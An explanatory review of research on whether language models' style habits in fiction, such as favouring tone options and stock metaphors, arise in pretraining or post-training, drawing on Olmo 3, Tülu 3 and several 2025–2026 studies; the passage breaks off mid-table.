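# Do Language Models' Style Preferences in Creative Writing Come from Pretraining or from Alignment?

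## What counts as a style preference, and where in training could it arise?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People use these models to plan, draft and judge fiction, and researchers have described two patterns in the results. When a model chooses from a list of possible story elements, it tends to pick options about tone and voice more readily than options about plot and character. The stories that models write also share a manner that many readers recognise. "Style preference" is a loose term for both patterns, and it does not imply that the model wants anything.

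Developers train a model in several rounds, on different texts and towards different objectives. The habits could enter at any of them.

### The training stages

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The developer gathers a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model to give a higher probability to each token in that text, given the tokens before it. The resulting base model continues documents and is not particularly inclined to follow requests. Given the line "Write a story about a bus driver", it may well add a second writing exercise, because that is a likely continuation on a web page.

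Many developers now end this phase with a smaller amount of selected data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion tokens to help the model handle long documents. The model after all three stages still counts as the base model.

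Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used about 939,000 prompts for this stage in *Tülu 3*. They generally kept existing answers written by people or by leading models such as GPT-4o, and they had GPT-4o write new answers for prompts that had none or whose answers came from a weaker model.

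The next stage, preference tuning, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Lambert and colleagues assembled 354,192 such pairs. The objective is to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

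The preferences used in training from "human feedback" often don't come from people. For some of their pairs, Ettinger and colleagues took the better answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the worse one from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion, assuming that the larger model writes better answers. For other pairs, a GPT model judged which answer was better.

The last stage in both recipes is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems or instructions to write exactly three paragraphs, and receives a reward when the answer passes. These checks don't directly reward good prose. But Olmo 3's version also includes general conversation, where another language model grades the answers, so the grader's style preferences can still influence the model at this stage.

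In this literature, "aligned" means that a model has been through post-training, regardless of how well its values match anyone's.

### Why the evidence comes from a few open models

To find out where a habit began, a researcher needs copies of the model from before and after each training stage, and preferably the texts used in that stage. Commercial developers seldom supply either. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot know whether a given text was in the pretraining data of proprietary models or of most models with downloadable weights. The survey also found no study of exactly how much narrative text pretraining corpora contain.

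Two model families from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle fill much of the gap. Olmo 3, which comes in 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions, was released with its pretraining data, its post-training data and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage. The institute also published Tülu 3's post-training data and its checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR, but it built Tülu 3 on Llama 3.1, a Meta base model whose pretraining data is not public. A researcher can therefore trace a phrase back to Tülu 3's example answers, but not to the pretraining data.

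A few other families are as open as Olmo 3. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, released full training data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints for its predecessor, OLMo 2, with post-training modelled on Tülu 3. *Represented but misread* (2026) also uses Apertus 1.5, a family where DPO comes after reinforcement learning instead of before it. This order helps separate the effects of DPO from changes that merely happen late in training. Olmo 3 also has a variant called RL-Zero, which is trained by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT.

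Olmo 3 Instruct, the model meant for ordinary conversation, begins its SFT from the SFT checkpoint of a sibling model, Think, rather than from the base model. Think had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues started from Think because doing so raised average benchmark scores by 3.3 points. Anyone who compares the base model with the Instruct SFT checkpoint is therefore measuring the combined effect of two rounds of fine-tuning.

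### Style and content

Suppose a story is about a bus driver who finds a wallet on the back seat and keeps the cash. A week later, he drives a hired coach to a funeral and recognises the dead man from the licence in the wallet.

The theft, the funeral, the driver and the coach are the story's content. Style is how the writer tells the story. One version could open, "I kept it. Sixty quid and a driving licence." Another could open, "Dennis had always supposed himself the sort of man who hands things in." The events are the same, but the narrator, the sentence length and the distance from the character differ. A writer could also keep the clipped first-person voice and change the content to a nurse who pockets a ring.

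Many choices fall between the two. Suppose the story opens at the funeral and reveals the theft only on the last page. The events are the same, so by the rule just given the new order is a matter of style. But *Style over Story* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2025) puts temporal structure under Event, alongside plot, and keeps Style for voice, tone and narration. The studies also classify emotion differently. *Style over Story* treats tone as part of Style, whereas *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures theme, emotion and style separately. It measures style with a numerical representation of text trained to respond to manner and ignore subject matter. If a model made the funeral scene less sad, the change could count as style under the first scheme, but as emotion and not style under the second. So two studies that both report an effect on "style" may have found different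 things.

### Four phenomena under one name

A selection preference is a tendency to pick style options over content options from a list, and it has to be judged against what the list offers. Jung and colleagues' list has 200 options, 50 each for style, events, characters and setting, so a model with no preference would take a quarter of its picks from style. The model picks options and justifies its choices but doesn't write a story.

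Output style consists of the constructions, rhythms and images that recur in the text a model writes. A single long story can show it.

Loss of variety means that many outputs become more alike, so it is visible only across a collection. It can affect content as much as style. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four current models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, for 20,000 stories with bare requests such as "Write a story." At least one of eleven words appeared in 88.3% of the stories, with "lighthouse" in 51.2% and "Elias" in 26.5%. The eleven words are names, jobs and places, so the finding concerns content and doesn't show whether the sentences were alike. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) studies the same sort of narrowing in ideas. For example, models asked for metaphors about time repeatedly produce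 rivers and thieves.

A judge's liking for certain prose is a habit of evaluation, a response to existing writing, whoever produced it. The judge may be a person, a reward model, or a language model asked to grade texts (an LLM judge).

A model can have one of these without the others. For example, a model offered ingredients for the bus driver's story might always choose "wry narrator" and "short sentences" over "a theft" and "a funeral". That is a strong selection preference, but the model could still write the story in flat prose, because choosing "wry" from a list doesn't require the ability to write wryly. A second model might choose the theft and the funeral every time, but write about them in the same hushed, simile-heavy prose it uses for everything. A third might write ten versions in ten distinct voices and name the driver Elias in all of them. A model that writes plainly might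 still rate the hushed version highest when judging stories.

The separation isn't perfect, because a model with a very strong output style has necessarily lost some variety of style. But a model could lose variety without its writing being recognizable as a machine's, for example if all its stories converged on competent magazine prose.

Training on a judge's preferences can also change how a model writes. Ettinger and colleagues report that LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, and that models trained on those judgments often become wordier. In a fifth of their unfiltered GPT-judged pairs, the preferred answer was longer by about 538 tokens or more. They therefore capped the difference at 100 tokens in the conversational part of the data. Length is a crude feature and reveals little about fiction, but the mechanism isn't specific to length. A judge's preference for ornate description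 could in principle reach a model's output the same way.

### Why "training data or alignment" is a false choice

Post-training has a great deal of data of its own, so tracing a stylistic habit to training data doesn't rule out alignment as its source. Olmo 3's Instruct model saw about 2.15 million prompts in SFT, more than 300,000 of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. Where the stored answers came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, Ettinger and colleagues replaced them with answers from GPT-4.1. Much of the prose in the example answers therefore came from another aligned model, which had been through its own preference tuning. By imitating those answers, Olmo 3 could pick up a mannerism that preference tuning had instilled in GPT-4.1, even before Olmo 3's own preference tuning began.

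Base models are also trained on text written by chat models, which further blurs the line between pretraining and alignment. Olmo 3's midtraining mix includes 1.1 billion tokens of the Tülu 3 example answers, with the markers that separate speakers stripped out, and 5 billion tokens of Flan, an older set of instruction data. The sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic make up more than half of the mix's 100 billion tokens. Most of this synthetic text is mathematics, code and question answering, so it gives little reason to expect a particular style in fiction. It is also under 2% of the base model's total training text, and Hamilton and Mimno describe the pretraining documents as predominantly human-written. Still, a base model of this kind doesn't purely reflect how people wrote before chatbots. Fortier and colleagues found that the base model of Qwen3, a Chinese model family,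 settled on stock metaphors with less prompting than the others they tested, which they suggest may be because it was trained on more instruction-like text.

One stage of training may also strengthen a preference that another began. Hamilton and Mimno found the name "Elara" about 1.2 times per million words in the fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data, 108 times per million in the fiction in its post-training data, and 1,221 times per million in the generated stories. The first increase is in the data, and training added the further elevenfold rise. This comparison is rough, because the last figure pools four models and the first two describe the data of only one. Of the 78,958 stories they identified in Olmo 3's post-training data, only 3,053 contained any of the eleven words, so the models are not simply reproducing the most common stories they were trained on. Hamilton and Mimno suspect,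 but did not test, that alignment steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both frequent in that data, and towards whatever harmless stories remain.

With a chain like that, it is better to ask what would happen to the habit if a developer changed one stage and held the others fixed, because the question of which stage is "the" source has no good answer.

### Three hypotheses

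The first hypothesis is that pretraining causes the preference. The base model already has it at close to full strength, and post-training only makes it visible by getting the model to answer requests. If so, the preference would survive if a developer used quite different example answers and preference pairs, but a different pretraining corpus would weaken or change it.

Under the second hypothesis, post-training causes the preference. The base model doesn't have it, and it appears during SFT, preference tuning or RLVR. Post-training the same base model on other data or with other rewards would then produce other habits. Li and colleagues attribute a good part of the flatness they measure in model-written fiction to post-training, though they add that they cannot tell from their design which data or reward signals are responsible. The model might be copying a style from its example answers,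 or the reward might be pushing it towards a style that few of the examples have.

The third possibility is that post-training amplifies a tendency already present in the base model, turning a slight preference for certain choices into a consistent one. If so, the habit should be measurable but weak in the base model, and both kinds of intervention should matter. For repeated ideas, Fortier and colleagues take a position between this one and the first. They argue that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but does not introduce it.

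Each hypothesis may hold for some phenomena but not others. Stock metaphors could come from pretraining and the lighthouses from preference data, but neither fact would explain why a model picks "wry narrator" from a list.

All three make a claim about the base model, which is the hardest model to examine. Researchers can ask an aligned model for a story, but they have to give a base model the beginning of a text to continue. A difference between the two outputs may then come from the prompt rather than the training, a problem known as the interface confound. Li and colleagues gave their base model the raw opening of each story and gave the later checkpoints the same opening wrapped in a chat instruction, so they warn that the change from base model to SFT in their results reflects both the change in prompt format and the effect of training.

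## Do language models choose style over story content?

The main evidence that they do comes from *Style over Story*. Jung and colleagues, a digital humanities group at KAIST in South Korea, posted it as a preprint in October 2025 and published it in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. A model that writes weak plots may give plot little weight or may be bad at plotting, and reading its stories won't show which. To separate preference from ability, the group asked models to choose the elements of a story without writing it.

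### The selection task

Each of the 200 options is a single sentence. The four elements have five categories each, with ten options per category. In one Event option, a character overhears a conversation and learns that a loved one has led a secret life. Character options describe the protagonist's motives, social status or identity, and Setting options describe a period, a place, a political order or a set of social norms. The five Style categories are Tone & Mood, Narrative Perspective, Temporal Structure, Syntax & Sentence Structure, and "Write like X", which covers ten authors from Dostoevsky to Han Kang.

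Jung and colleagues gave the task to six commercial models: GPT-4.1, o4-mini and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Qwen-Max from Alibaba. Each model did the task under each of three instructions. The Basic instruction told the model only that it was a writer. The Quality instruction described it as a highly skilled writer known for technical excellence, and the Creativity instruction described it as an innovator who breaks the conventional rules of storytelling.

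The task had five versions. In the main version, the model saw all 200 options in random order, without the names of the elements, and had to pick exactly 20 for a single story. It gave a reason for each pick and then assessed how well the 20 would work together. The second version used the same mixed list but let the model pick any number of options. Two more versions showed one element at a time, and the model picked any number of options in one and exactly five in the other. The last version showed all four lists with their labels and required five picks from each.

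The experiment had 8,820 runs, with 30 repetitions of every condition and 160 extra repetitions of the main version. The main estimate uses the 2,880 extra runs (six models × three instructions × 160 repetitions). The main finding depends on the mixed list, because a version that requires five picks from every element can't show a preference between elements.

### Seven picks in twenty

Jung and colleagues report how often models picked from each element relative to Event. The four ratios add up to 5.04, so about 4.0 of the 20 picks (20 ÷ 5.04) came from Event. Multiplying 4.0 by each of the other ratios gives the number of picks from the other elements.

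| Element | Ratio to Event (95% interval) | Approximate picks out of 20 | Picks expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 1.78 (1.74–1.82) | 7.1 | 5 |
| Setting | 1.28 (1.25–1.31) | 5.1 | 5 |
| Event | 1.00 | 4.0 | 5 |
| Character | 0.98 (0.96–1.01) | 3.9 | 5 |

Out of 20 picks, Style gets about two more than expected by chance, and Event and Character each get about one fewer. The tilt is clear but smaller than the paper's title suggests, since nearly 13 picks still go to content. Models also picked Setting, which is content, 28% more often than Event, so the tilt isn't simply a preference for form over content.

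The intervals are narrow because there were so many runs. They describe how much the result would vary if the same models chose again from the same 200 sentences. A different set of sentences could change the ratios much more. The paper has only one set, which its authors wrote and nobody outside the group has validated.

Changing the instruction did not meaningfully change how often models picked Style. Under Creativity, models picked Event 19% less often than under Basic, Character 29% less often, and Setting 36% more often. Much of the increase in Setting came from surreal and extraterrestrial places. Jung and colleagues interpret this as a stereotyped idea of creativity, in which an unusual setting substitutes for an unusual plot. A rough calculation puts Setting at about six picks under this instruction, which reduces Style's lead over it to about one pick.

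GPT-4.1 is the outlier, picking Style 64% more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which picked it least. If the reported ratios are simple averages, GPT-4.1 picked Style nine or ten times out of 20 and Gemini just under six. So all six models lean toward Style, though most lean less strongly than the pooled figure.

The individual picks are much less stable than the totals. *Narrative Landscape* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same six models and the same 2,880-run design to measure how much a model repeats its picks. Under the Quality instruction, two runs of GPT-5 shared on average nine or ten of their 20 picks, and the model used only 113 of the 200 options across all its runs. Two runs of Qwen-Max shared about three picks, compared with about two expected by chance. A model can therefore favour Style at a steady rate without a fixed set of favourite options. Qwen's preference in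 particular is a slight statistical lean in choices that are otherwise close to random.

### The surplus is all tone and mood

Within Style, models picked Tone & Mood 127% more often than Narrative Perspective, the reference category. They picked Temporal Structure about as often as Narrative Perspective, Syntax & Sentence Structure 39% less often, and "Write like X" 65% less often.

Dividing Style's 7.1 picks in these proportions gives Tone & Mood about 3.1, compared with one expected by chance. The other four categories together get about 4.0, compared with four expected by chance. So all of Style's surplus over chance comes from the ten sentences about tone and mood. The remaining Style options do about as well as Setting and slightly better than Event or Character.

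Whether models favor style over content depends partly on which categories count as style. Jung and colleagues list temporal structure under Style but also mention it when they describe Event, and some readers would count the choice of narrator as content too. Without those two categories, Style would have 30 options and about 4.4 picks, still well above the three expected by chance, because it would still include Tone & Mood. But if tone counts as emotion, which Li and colleagues measured separately from style, the remaining Style options are not picked more often than chance. It is therefore more exact to say that models over-select sentences about mood.

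Jung and colleagues interpret the low figure for "Write like X" as a sign that models favour a generalised, recognisable style over a particular author's voice, but their own list gives some reason for doubt. Five of the Tone & Mood options describe the styles of five "Write like X" authors without naming them, and the models picked the ones based on Virginia Woolf and James Baldwin about twice as often as chance would predict. The models may therefore have been avoiding the name or the request to imitate, rather than the distinctive voice. The "Write like X" options are also only four or five words long, while the paper's standard is 15 to 20, so they give a model much less reason to pick them. GPT-5 never picked one of these options, while Qwen-Max picked them more than seven times as often as Gemini did. Developers' policies on imitating authors could explain this gap, though the study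 doesn't test this.

### Is style just easier?

One possible explanation that Jung and colleagues consider is that models choose Style because they are better at it. Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguish formal linguistic competence, the command of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the use of language to reason and to deal with the world. They find that language models have strong formal competence but persistent limits in functional competence. Keeping up a melancholy tone draws mostly on formal competence. Writing a plot in which a theft in chapter one has the right consequences in chapter nine also takes functional competence, because the model must keep track of who knows what and why people act.

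This explanation also requires the model to have learned during training that plans built on tone turn out well. Being good at something doesn't by itself make a model choose it.

Three of the six models, o4-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, work through a problem at length before answering. These three picked Style least often, which fits this account, since better reasoning might make models more likely to choose plot. But the six models come from four companies and differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

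To test directly whether ease explains the preference for Style, Jung and colleagues ran GPT-4.1, the model that favored Style most, 320 more times under the Basic instruction with two new prompts. One asked for the 20 options that would contribute most to "high overall narrative quality", and the other for the 20 that would contribute most to "ease of execution". They argue that if ease were the whole reason for picking Style, a model asked for easy options should pick Style at least as often. It picked Style 11% less often, Event 22% more often and Character 13% more often.

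When asked about quality, GPT-4.1 favours Style by more than its own ratings of ease would predict. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the ability account, in which it picks style options only because it rates them as easy.

It is much weaker evidence that ease plays no part. Over the two prompts together, Style received about 9.9 of 20 picks, 2.54 times as many as Event. If the runs were split evenly between the prompts, Style received roughly 10.5 picks when the question was about quality and 9.3 when it was about ease. So GPT-4.1 named style options as the easy ones almost twice as often as chance would predict. Ease could account for most of the surplus over chance, with the judgment of quality adding about one pick.

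The Style list also includes some very demanding options, such as a story told almost entirely in the future tense, or one in which several unreliable narrators address the reader as "you". A model choosing the easiest options would drop these, which would lower Style's total even if ordinary style options seemed easier than ordinary plot options. The test also measures only what a model rates as easy, which differs from what it does well. None of the other five models took the test.

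### Options that fit any story

A more mundane explanation is that tone options are easy to combine. One specifies vivid but ordinary imagery and "a grounded, relatable mood", which suits the bus driver who keeps the wallet and would suit almost any other story. By contrast, picking an Event option set on a space station where gravity responds to emotions rules out most of the settings on the list. A model that has to fit 20 choices into one story and then defend their compatibility has good reason to prefer options that rule out few others.

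This would explain the pattern within Style rather well. One story can combine several of the mood options, but it can't easily fit three different narrators, and "Write like Fyodor Dostoevsky" conflicts with "Write like Octavia Butler". The pattern is similar for Character options, where models picked Motive options about three and a half times as often as Social Status options. A protagonist can have several motives but usually has only one social status.

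Some Event options continue others. In one, a friend's confession makes a character decide to look for the truth despite the danger. In its follow-up, a character is compelled to seek an unimaginable truth after a friend's confession. Models picked this follow-up nearly four times as often as chance would predict, but they mostly avoided a different follow-up, in which a character abandons a dream. Models generally favoured positive turning points over negative ones, so they may have picked the first follow-up more for its hopeful content than for its connection to another option.

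Padding isn't the main cause of the surplus for Tone & Mood. If models were adding harmless mood options to reach 20 picks, the category should lose much of its share when they can pick any number. But no category's share fell by more than 1.5 percentage points when the fixed number was removed, and the surplus for Tone & Mood is about ten points. The need for compatible options could still contribute, because models were choosing for a single story even without a fixed number. Asking for one option at a time would remove that need, but none of the five versions did this.

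The wording of the options may also influence the models' choices. Several tone options include praise, such as "layered, complex scenes" or "subtle emotional nuance", while the Event options mostly just describe what happens. The prompt asks which options would help "write a better narrative", and an option that already contains praise is easier to justify. Jung and colleagues matched most of the options for length and grammar, but not for how flattering they sound.

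There is also no human baseline. The models' choices are compared only with chance, and there is no reason to assume that good writers pick at random. Some novelists begin with a voice and find the plot later. If experienced writers also gave Style seven picks out of 20, the models' choices would need no special explanation. If writers gave it three, the models' preference for it would be stronger than it now appears. No other group appears to have published a replication with human writers or downloadable models. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may choose differently.

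### Does a choice predict the writing?

The finding's practical importance depends on whether a model that picks mood over plot also writes that way. Jung and colleagues define "behavior" as selection within their task and leave the link to written stories for later work. The research they cite on other subjects is mixed. Some studies of personality questionnaires found that models' descriptions of themselves don't match what they do, while Rozado (2025) found that standard political tests and analyses of models' writing gave largely similar results.

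Economists distinguish between the preferences people state and the preferences their choices reveal. Whether picking from a list counts as stated or revealed depends on the definition. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) contrasts the principles a model gives in answer to general questions with the decisions it makes in concrete scenarios, and counts the decisions as revealed preferences. By that definition, planning a story might qualify. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and requires the model to carry out the option it chooses. By that standard, the picks in *Style over Story* are stated preferences, since no model had to turn its 20 options into a story.

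Wang and colleagues used the stricter design. They gave 20 models pairs of tasks and had each model name its choice on the first line of its answer, then do the task. Given a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models chose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models also had more consistent preferences. Earlier research on stated preferences found the same, which is some evidence that the two methods can agree on broad patterns. But none of the tasks involved choosing how to tell a story, so the results don't apply directly to storytelling.

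In a matching experiment for fiction, a model would choose options from a list and write the story, and researchers would then check whether the prose follows those choices. They would also check whether the favoured moods appear in stories written without a list. No study seems to have done this.

The closest available evidence comes from finished stories by other models. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) collected 10,272 published short stories by human authors and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to infer a prompt that could have led to each. Five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote stories from those prompts. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five, scored every story on 304 features. Of these, 257 were about narrative matters such as plot, character and time, 39 were about style, and the remaining eight belonged to other dimensions but depended on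 style.

A classifier that used only the narrative features to separate human from model-written stories scored 93.2 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights the two groups equally. With only the 39 style features, it scored 85.8. Russell and colleagues found that 79% of the model-written stories had no subplots, compared with 57% of the human ones, and that narrators spelled out the theme in 77% of the model-written stories, compared with 52% of the human ones.

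So the models' stories differ from those of published authors in content and structure as well as in prose. The results don't show that prose differs less, because there were far more narrative features than style features, and classifiers trained on the raw text scored above 99. The comparison is also biased towards finding large differences in plot, because the human stories came first and a short prompt can't include all their complications. Still, it would be wrong to infer from *Style over Story* that models have a distinctive taste in style and an ordinary one in plot.

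The two studies are consistent on models' preference for positive developments but seem to disagree about chronology. In the selection task, models picked positive turning points about twice as often as chance would predict and negative ones about a third as often. In *StoryScope*, 47% of model-written stories resolved in inner understanding or acceptance, compared with 27% of human ones. Models in the selection task also over-selected, by a factor of 1.85, a setting in which past, present and future no longer arrive in order, whereas the newer models' stories were more linear than the human ones. A model may pick "broken time" from a list and then tell the story in chronological order. Because the studies used different models and baselines, they can't establish whether a model's selections predict how it writes, and that link still needs to be tested.

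### What the choices say about training

Jung and colleagues tested six post-trained models and no base models. They chose systems that novelists use, and they explicitly do not attribute the preference to scale, architecture or training stage.

The agreement among four companies' models suggests a shared cause, which could be either pretraining or alignment. The companies all pretrain on large amounts of web text, which contains a great deal of advice about voice and tone. They also all train their models to give answers that people or other models rate highly, and raters may reward a plan that sounds literary. The stability of Style under different instructions doesn't show which stage is responsible, since a habit from either could survive a change of prompt.

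The selection task could be run on the open checkpoints of a model family such as Olmo 3, although a base model would need the list presented as text it can continue. Until someone does that, any account of how pretraining or preference tuning produced the tilt towards mood must rely on other evidence, because the tilt has been shown only in finished assistants.

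## How could pretraining produce the preference?

Pretraining doesn't reward good writing, so if a preference for mood or a recognisable style begins there, it must come from the text in the corpus and how a prompt draws on it.

### Common patterns and narrow prompts

The simplest mechanism is frequency. If web pages often continue "time is a" with "river", a model that predicts those pages well gives "river" a high probability, so many of the metaphors sampled from it will compare time to a river. A common sampling setting called top-p can add to the effect. At a value of 0.9, it keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens that together cover at least 90% of the probability, which removes rare continuations at every step.

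But a corpus contains many kinds of text, and a prompt makes some of them far more relevant than others. If k stands for a kind of document, then

P(continuation | prompt) = Σₖ P(k | prompt) × P(continuation | k, prompt).

The prompt sets the weight P(k | prompt) on each kind of text k. Suppose 2% of a corpus is explanatory articles with five headers per thousand words, and the other 98% has one header per hundred thousand words. The corpus then averages about 0.11 headers per thousand words. A prompt that asks for an explanation moves nearly all the weight to the articles, so a model that predicts correctly writes five headers per thousand words, about 45 times the corpus average, without having been trained to favor headers.

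Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, calls this "context shift" and adds that some features sustain themselves. Once a text has one header, another becomes likely, because documents with headers usually have several. Similarly, in fiction, a hushed opening paragraph could make a hushed second paragraph more likely, even if the model would have written differently after another opening.

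A request for "a story" may also lead a model to draw on a narrow range of fiction, because such requests are often followed by writing exercises and sample stories but seldom by novels. The range matters because style varies across human fiction. Li and colleagues compared human stories from *The New Yorker*, from a collection written to prompts and from a public story-sharing site. The magazine's fiction differed in style from the other two collections, which clustered together.

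Either mechanism could explain why models pick tone and mood from a list. A prompt that asks a skilled writer to choose story elements resembles writing advice or a book review, which may discuss tone more than particular plots. No published study appears to have tested this, and the available evidence is about repeated ideas and surface markers.

### Metaphors before and after fine-tuning

Fortier and colleagues make the most detailed case that convergence begins in pretraining. They started with the post-training checkpoints of four models, Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters and Tülu 3 at 8 and 70 billion. Each checkpoint answered each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the cosine similarity between answers to the same prompt. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in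 the same direction.

The averages were already between 0.71 and 0.81 after SFT, and were between 0.81 and 0.84 after the final stage. The prompts that produced the most uniform answers after SFT largely continued to do so, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between consecutive stages. Fortier and colleagues conclude that the convergence precedes preference tuning, which adds only modestly to it. This fits Olmo 3 well, since DPO added about 0.03 to its average. But in the smaller Tülu 3 model, DPO raised the average from 0.706 to 0.802, about a third of the way to 1.

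This comparison leaves out base models because they would have needed different prompts, so it can't show whether the similarity came from SFT or was already present in the base models. To find out, the group fine-tuned a base model on examples whose content they controlled.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 950 examples from LIMA, a small set of selected instructions and answers that contains no metaphor tasks, plus 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope), and none used the vehicles (the things a metaphor compares its topic to) that the model later favoured for them. The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. Its favourite vehicles were a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt, a map for language and a compass for hope. On average, the favourite appeared in 39%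 of a topic's metaphors.

Next, they added one metaphor per test topic to the training set and trained a separate model for each of four conditions. When the added metaphors used the most common vehicles, those vehicles rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers. When they used the sixth most common vehicles, those reached only 1% to 12%. In the last condition, the vehicles were foods, which the model had never produced for these topics. One added metaphor compared time to a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon. The model wrote no sandwich metaphors, and 48% of its metaphors about time still compared it to a river.

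Most of these runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This might have limited what the model could learn, but the foods also didn't appear when the group repeated the experiment and trained all the weights.

Finally, Fortier and colleagues prompted three base models directly. With the plain opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the vehicles were varied and included a rubber band and a worm. With three well-known metaphors in front of the opening, or with "Sure! Happy to help." before it, the models settled on a few favourites. The assistant-like version produced the strongest convergence:

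| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

They argue from these results that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but can't introduce it. At a minimum, they have shown that a base model can produce stock images at high rates, so this kind of repetition doesn't require preference tuning.

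### Did fine-tuning only reveal the favourites?

Fine-tuning can introduce an implausible vehicle, though in this experiment it took many repetitions. The model learned the food metaphor about time when the training set contained five to seven copies of it, but not when it contained one. Training made about 14 passes through the data, so 14 exposures were too few and the model needed roughly 70 to 100. A commercial SFT set can contain millions of examples, though, and seven that share a stock image would not be unusual in it. It is unknown whether the number of copies or their share of the whole set matters.

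Light fine-tuning also changed Llama's most common vehicle for three of the five topics, compared with the base model given the assistant-like prompt. Nostalgia went from a time machine to a photograph, language from a bridge to a map, and hope from a light to a compass. The changes in percentage that Fortier and colleagues report imply that the photograph reached about 79%, though no training example had used it. The base model could presumably already produce the photograph, so "amplified" may still be the right word. But if a thousand examples can determine which of many latent associations dominates, a developer's choice of examples strongly affects what the reader sees.

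With all weights trained, the model that had seen nostalgia compared to a cupcake never wrote about cupcakes, but its use of photographs fell from about 79% to 32%. In the LoRA runs with food examples, the favourite's average share across the five topics fell from 39% to 32%. An odd example may weaken a habit even when the model doesn't copy it. These drops give some reason to doubt Fortier and colleagues' suggestion that more diverse instruction data might not directly solve homogeneity, although they could also be ordinary variation between training runs.

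The prompts to the base models are also less neutral than "revealing" implies. The three metaphors in the original few-shot prompt included "Love is a battlefield where nobody wins," and a model that adds another cliché to a list of clichés is following the pattern in its prompt. When the group used a different set of common examples, 99% of Llama's metaphors about time were rivers or thieves. With less conventional examples, built on a library, a garden and a kettle, the figure fell to 29%, and the other answers compared time to 26 different things. Examples from nature moved the answers towards mist, seeds and fog. The base model's most common metaphor, and whether any metaphor dominates, therefore depends on the prompt. This is what one would expect if the prompt selects a slice of the corpus, and it makes it hard to say which distribution is the base model's own preference.

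Simple frequency explains the preference less well. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency in the pretraining corpus could not by itself predict convergence, and Hamilton and Mimno's counts of the name "Elara" in Olmo 3's corpora support this. Frequency within the relevant part of the corpus could still matter, since a phrase that is rare on the whole web may be very common on pages that explain what a metaphor is. Fortier's group didn't trace the favourites to particular documents, so this remains a guess.

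Sampling contributed a little to the preference. Without the top-p cut-off, the favourite's average share in the fine-tuned model fell from 39% to 30%, but the favourite didn't change for any of the five topics.

The largest gap for this question is that a metaphor's vehicle is part of its content rather than its style. "Time is a river" can be one flat clause or the start of a long, ornate sentence, and counting rivers doesn't distinguish them. The published samples suggest that style may behave differently. Claude, itself an aligned model, generated the added metaphors, and the food examples follow the comparison with a long qualifying phrase. The model trained on them kept its own vehicles but wrote in a similar style, as in a photograph "kept not for what it records but for the crackling paper". The base models' samples are mostly plainer, such as "a warm blanket that keeps memories close".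 This is only an impression, because nobody measured the difference and the base models were limited to 30 tokens instead of 100. If the difference held up, 35 examples would have been enough to change the model's style while leaving its choice of vehicles almost unchanged.

### Is the manner independent of alignment?

Mahapatra's study does measure style, at least loosely, and makes the bolder claim that the "AI voice" doesn't depend on alignment. It counts 24 markers in 1,000 texts from each of 13 existing models. Mahapatra divided each marker's frequency in a model's output by its frequency in a sample of the model's pretraining corpus. Where that corpus isn't public, Mahapatra used the Pile, an open corpus from 2020, instead. A ratio of 1 means that the model uses the marker as often as the baseline text does. Across the models, the ratio averaged about 169 for headers, 50 for "in conclusion",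 37 for "delve into" and 0.03 for semicolons.

The claim about alignment depends on four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models:

| Pair | Mean ratio, base | Mean ratio, instruct | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
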